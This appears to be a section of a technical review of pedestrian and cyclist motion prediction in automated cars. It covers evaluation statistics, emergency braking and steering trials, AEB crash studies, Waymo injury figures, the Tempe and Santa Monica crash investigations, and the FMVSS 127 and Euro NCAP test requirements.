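A lower false-alarm rate takes more data to demonstrate. If a system raises no false alarm in t hours, its true rate is below about 3/t per hour with 95% confidence. Three hours of data on people waiting at kerbs, with no false alarms, would support a claim of less than one an hour, which might be enough for easing off the accelerator. A claim of less than one in 1,000 hours, for emergency braking, needs 3,000 hours without a false alarm, and the whole PIE dataset lasts six hours.

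Starts, stops and turns each need their own results. The permitted rate of false reports should be much lower for stops than for starts, because a false report of a stop may make the car drive on towards somebody who is still walking. Cyclists turning left in front of a car are rare in any dataset, so an average over all cases would hide errors in predicting those turns.

The results should also be split by how long each cyclist had been observed. The head-track network in the moving car took nearly three times as long to recognise a cyclist's start when it had 0.12 seconds of track instead of a full second. A single average over all cyclists would therefore depend mainly on how many of them had been in view for a while.

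Tests also have to count missed transitions. If a test averages lead time only over the starts a system recognised, the system can look faster by missing the difficult ones. Reporting the share of all starts recognised within, say, half a second of the reference event avoids this. The reference event has to be the same for every system.

Finally, the test needs enough starts on streets that the developers didn't use for training. If detection times vary from one start to the next with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the average over 40 starts is uncertain by about 0.03 seconds, which is as large as the measured advantage of the Aschaffenburg network over the filter. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.01 seconds would take 400 starts, and another 400 examples for every other transition and observation period.

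## Has better prediction been shown to prevent collisions?

A forecast prevents a collision only if a car acts on it in time. To measure what earlier recognition adds, researchers would have to drive the same car, with the same sensors and brakes, towards the same pedestrians with and without the early recogniser. The tests on tracks and real roads instead compare braking with steering, cars that have automatic emergency braking (AEB) with cars that don't, or robotaxis with human drivers. These tests show how well complete systems work, but mostly not how much the forecast contributed. The simulation of a car overtaking cyclists did connect forecasts to a planner, but the simulated cyclists never reacted to the car.

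### A car that chooses between braking and steering

A car that is too close to stop may still be able to steer around a person. Keller, Dang and colleagues (2011), in *Active pedestrian safety by automatic braking and evasive steering*, built a prototype that chooses between braking and steering at speeds up to 50 km/h. It uses a stereo camera to detect pedestrians by appearance and movement. Combining these improved detection and gave a better estimate of the pedestrians' sideways speed.

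The team ran 22 scenarios on a test track with real pedestrians and a dummy. In the scenarios they could repeat exactly, the dummy came out from behind an obstruction into the car's path. In more than 40 trials the car carried out the intended manoeuvre, braking if it could still stop and steering if it couldn't. This is good evidence that a car can decide and act within a fraction of a second. The trials barely test whether it can recognise a start, though, because the dummy was presumably already moving when it came into the camera's view.

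Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, went further by giving the car a forecast with stated uncertainty. They designed it for the four most frequent types of serious pedestrian accident in German records, which account for 75.4% of 1,541 pedestrians killed or severely injured. The car has radar and cameras. In normal driving it steers while a human controls the speed, and it takes emergency action only when it predicts a collision:

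1. It forecasts the pedestrian's path. If it has fewer than three past observations, it extends the present speed and direction in a straight line. Otherwise it uses a recurrent network. A second network, trained on noisy and shortened tracks, takes over when the track looks unreliable, for example because the person's heading suddenly flips.
2. It calculates many possible braking and steering manoeuvres. Steering has to stay within the lane, as the regulation on steering systems requires, and has to be gentle enough for a human to regain control after a malfunction.
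3. For each manoeuvre and each future moment, it draws random positions from the forecast and counts how many would touch the car. It multiplies that share by the severity of the impact, which depends mainly on the car's kinetic energy, and adds up the results.
4. It carries out the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

Suppose 30 of 100 sampled positions touch the car if it drives on, and a hit that is sure to happen at full speed counts as 100. Driving on then has a risk of 30. If braking halves the impact speed, the energy falls to a quarter and the risk to 7.5. If steering leaves only 5 positions touching the car at full speed, its risk is 5, so the car steers.

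Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the forecaster separately on 40,930 recorded pedestrian tracks, to which they added noise like that of their own car's sensors. For predictions 1.1 seconds ahead, the noise raised the ordinary network's error by 461% and the noise-trained network's error by 65%. At 7.6 seconds, the ordinary network's error tripled to 6.48 metres. On clean data, the ordinary network made better short- and medium-range predictions, so a network that does better on carefully prepared recordings can do worse in a car.

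They also simulated the car's choice of manoeuvre as a pedestrian crossed at constant speed and the forecasts became increasingly uncertain. When the pedestrian was heading for the middle of the car, using their risk measure led to the right manoeuvre more often than using distance alone. The two did about equally well when the pedestrian was heading for the front corner. Most of the remaining errors came from a preliminary check that tested whether one predicted path would hit the car. When the forecast is very uncertain, that path may miss the car even though many other possible paths would hit it. Without the check, the risk measure worked far better under uncertainty. The simulated car never carried out its decisions, so the simulation did not test whether better choices prevented collisions.

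On the track, the car drove at 50 km/h towards a dummy crossing at 1.67 m/s. An obstruction hid the dummy until it was a set distance from the road.

| Situation | Obstruction to road | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to brake | 3.65 m | Braking avoided a collision in 64.7% of runs |
| Too late to brake, time to steer | 1.25 m | Steering avoided a collision in 88.2% of runs |
| Dummy passes just in front of the car | – | Needless emergency response in 50% of runs |

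The first two percentages are consistent with 11 and 15 successes in 17 runs each. If the team made that few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

The distance of 1.25 metres also allows a rough estimate of the system's delay. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of the 4-metre lane has its corner 1.1 metres inside the lane, so the dummy reached it about 1.4 seconds after coming into view. With the brakes of the earlier examples, a car at 50 km/h can still stop if it triggers braking at least 1.07 seconds before it would hit the dummy. This car could no longer stop, so it probably either took more than 0.3 seconds to detect the dummy, forecast its path and decide to brake, or had slower brakes.

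In further runs, the team limited the car to either braking or steering. Braking did better when nothing blocked the view or when the dummy appeared two metres from the lane, and steering did better at 1.5 metres. At one metre, steering avoided only one collision. When a collision still happened, braking always reduced the impact speed, and steering always made the dummy hit the car's side instead of its front. Accident data suggest that people who hit the side a metre behind the front are about half as likely to be killed or severely injured as those hit by the front.

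None of these runs shows that a better forecast avoids more collisions. The team compared braking with steering on the track but did not compare forecasters. The dummy crossed at a steady pace, which a straight-line forecast predicts well, and it couldn't stop or step back as a person might. The emergency responses in half of the near misses may be the clearest sign of where a forecast could help. The car has to distinguish someone who will narrowly clear it from someone who won't, and Tolksdorf and colleagues deliberately tuned it to react when in doubt.

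### AEB in real crashes

Many cars already brake automatically for pedestrians. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared US cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB), using models that offered it as an option. It compared their pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year and, separately, their pedestrian crashes relative to a type of crash that AEB can't affect. AEB cut the risk of a pedestrian crash by 25 to 27% and the risk of a crash that injured a pedestrian by 29 to 30%. The study found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting, at speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or while the car was turning.

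*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) examined Swedish crashes from 2012 to 2022. The study had no data on how far each car had driven, so it used the number of times cars were struck from behind as a stand-in. Cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) hit 438 pedestrians and were struck from behind 1,361 times, a ratio of 0.32. Cars without it hit 1,690 pedestrians and were struck from behind 4,206 times, a ratio of 0.40, so the ratio was 20% lower with AEB. The table shows the reductions with their 95% margins of error.

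| Condition | Pedestrian crashes | Cyclist crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% (±10) | 20% (±10) |
| Daylight | 20% (±12) | 20% (±12) |
| Darkness | 17% (±18) | 20% (±25) |
| Junctions | 34% (±16) | 13% (±18) |
| Straight roads | 11% (±14) | 34% (±15) |

In darkness, the margins of error include zero, so the data are consistent with either a real benefit or none. Amin and colleagues don't separate lit from unlit streets here, so some of the apparent benefit may come from lit streets.

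The method assumes that AEB doesn't change how often a car is hit from behind. If sudden automatic stops made these crashes 5% more frequent, the true reduction in pedestrian crashes would be 16% instead of 20%. The bias is probably small, because Cicchino's two methods gave nearly the same result and only one of them relies on a comparison with another type of crash.

These effects are real but far smaller than simulations predicted. Amin and colleagues cite a study that predicted 84 to 87% fewer pedestrian deaths, and in simulations of German collisions, AEB with an added vacuum brake reduced collisions by 68 to 82%. One explanation Amin and colleagues give is that manufacturers tune the systems too cautiously because they want to avoid repeated false alarms. If so, better prediction might let cars brake earlier without braking needlessly more often. This can't be tested with the crash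 records, which list light, weather, speed limit and type of road, but not whether the person was walking steadily or had just stepped off the kerb.

It is unclear whether AEB also makes the remaining collisions milder. Amin and colleagues found serious injuries in about 12% of the pedestrians and 8% of the cyclists treated in hospital, with almost no difference between cars with and without AEB. They suggest that the systems either prevented a crash completely or didn't brake at all.

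Rizzi, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *The safety effect of increased pedestrian protection, autonomous emergency braking for pedestrians*, used the same Swedish register and reached a different result. At speed limits up to 50 km/h, the average risk of a lasting impairment of at least 10% was 44% lower for pedestrians hit by cars with AEB than for those hit by cars without it, and 35% lower for cyclists. The researchers matched the cars by size, age and crash-test score, and left out collisions in which AEB could not have acted, such as those with reversing cars. This made the comparison fairer, but it included only 135 pedestrians hit by cars with AEB and 188 hit by cars without it, and they accepted results at the 90% level of significance.

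In both studies, there is also a risk that AEB looks less effective than it is. If it prevents the slow collisions entirely, only the fast ones remain in the data for cars with AEB, so the people those cars still hit will look badly hurt even if the braking helped.

### Robotaxis

Robotaxis constantly forecast other people's paths. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, they were in seven crashes with an injured pedestrian, where average human drivers would have had 93 (a 93% reduction), and nine with an injured cyclist, where human drivers would have had 65 (an 86% reduction).

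The two expected numbers come from police records. Waymo's researchers took the crash rate of ordinary passenger cars in the same counties, excluding freeways. They weighted it toward the districts where the robotaxis drive most, since dense areas have more crashes, and raised it because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

Without that last step, the expected numbers would be about 63 and 44, and the reductions would still be 89% and 80%. Chance matters more than that step because the observed numbers are small. Seven pedestrian crashes would be an unsurprising result if the true average were anywhere between 3 and 14, so the reduction could be as low as 85% or as high as 97%. For cyclists, the range is about 74% to 94%.

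Waymo reported that an earlier peer-reviewed paper by its researchers found similar reductions at 56.7 million miles, of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists. The result has therefore held while the distance grew almost fivefold. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and older cars without AEB, and it is not adjusted for the time of day. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

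*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares driverless cars with human drivers by the share of each type of crash, a method that needs no mileage data and covers every company that files reports. In Waymo's figures, pedestrian crashes make up about 9% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and about 4% of those involving its robotaxis. A lower share could mean fewer pedestrian crashes or more crashes of other types, so the mileage-based figures remain the better evidence on safety.

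These crash figures are still for whole cars. A Waymo car has lidar, cameras and radar, is never distracted by a phone, and brakes without waiting for a driver. Any of these could account for most of the reduction in crashes, whether or not the car predicts early that somebody is about to set off.

### Tempe, 2018: a path forecast that kept starting again

Investigations of single crashes can show more directly what a forecast contributed. In the Tempe crash, an Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The road was four lanes wide there, and she was coming from the left of the car, which was in the right-hand lane. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's program had recorded.

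| Seconds before impact | What the program took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
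| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The program predicted an object's path from its past positions and the typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to follow the lane. Whenever the class changed, the program discarded the past positions, so it had no speed from which to project a path. Unknown objects had no goal, and the program treated them as stationary. For a pedestrian away from a crossing, the program could have predicted a path across the road from her measured speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

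The pedestrian was walking across the road, and the NTSB's account mentions no sudden change of pace or direction. A straight line through her successive positions would have led into the car's lane. This simple rule is hard for learned forecasters to beat on average, and here the program's more elaborate method did worse because it discarded the earlier positions that the rule needs.

An earlier correct forecast would have left the car enough time to stop. The program limited braking to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² per second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. At 72 km/h, the car needed 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact. By then the program had been detecting her for 3.5 seconds, but it was forecasting that she would cycle along the next lane.

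The forecast was one of several failures. The program detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but waited a second before braking. Uber had built in this pause to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the program was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, so it began to slow gently instead. The car hit her at 63 km/h. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Assuming a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, full braking from the moment of detection would have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 km/h. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

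After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and to brake to soften a collision it can't prevent. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the pedestrian and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Of these cases, this comes closest to a before-and-after test of prediction. But it is the company's own estimate for one crash, and Uber had changed how the software combined its sensors as well as how it forecast paths.

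### Santa Monica, 2026: a child between parked cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes five cars queued in the opposite lane, facing the robotaxi. The girl got out of the last car by its right rear door, on the side away from the robotaxi, and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), below the 25 mph limit. It braked and struck her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

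According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the initial speed and the braking, but gives neither the speed at contact nor a comparison with a human driver.

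With the braking assumed in the earlier examples, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 4.7 metres, including the distance covered before the brakes act. A full stop would have taken less than half a metre more, so the car could have stopped in time by braking 0.06 seconds earlier. Many studies of early recognition on recordings report larger gains in time. But those gains come from watching someone's posture or first movement, and the queue of cars probably hid the girl until she was almost in the lane.

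The car could have known in advance that it was near a school during morning drop-off. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its own investigation with *ODI Resume* (2026), which mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The regulator is asking whether the car was cautious enough in those surroundings. The crash happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. A car still driving at 15 mph would have needed 4.2 metres to stop, so it would not have touched her with the same 4.7 metres available.

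A forecast can justify a lower speed of that kind without specifying which child will run out or when. In this case, the forecast would have had to cover people the car couldn't see, and none of the recognisers tested on starts, stops and turns makes such forecasts.

### What cars have to pass

US safety standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires automatic emergency braking that responds to pedestrians on all new light vehicles. In one of its tests, a pedestrian crosses the road from behind an obstruction. The regulator corrected an error in that scenario in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024). Carmakers originally had until 1 September 2029 to comply. Three lawyers explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) that litigation and a freeze under the Trump administration have left it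 unclear whether, when and in what form the rule will take effect.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, already tests much more than this. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has applied since January 2026. MathWorks, which lists the protocol's scenarios for its simulation software, includes adults crossing from the near and far side, an adult walking along the road, and a child who appears from behind an obstruction. Laboratories run these by day and by night, which matters because Cicchino found little benefit on unlit roads. In four versions of a cyclist scenario, the car turns across the rider's path. Euro NCAP has also added a test of whether a car helps to prevent someone from opening a door into a passing cyclist.

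A car developed to handle one exact test may fail when a detail changes, so Euro NCAP now asks manufacturers how well their systems cope with variations and checks the claims. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) groups the variations for frontal collisions under speed, starting position, clutter beside the road, obstruction and glare. In one variation, the adult crossing from the near side moves at 8 km/h, a slow run.

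None of these groups covers a change in a person's motion during the approach. "Turning" in the cyclist scenarios refers to the car, and no scenario name describes a rider who swerves left in front of it, or a pedestrian who walks up to the kerb and either stops or carries on. Obstructed scenarios rightly reward fast detection and strong braking. But a car that could recognise from a pedestrian's posture that she was about to set off would probably gain few points for it, and a car that braked for everybody standing at a kerb might not lose any in these scenarios.
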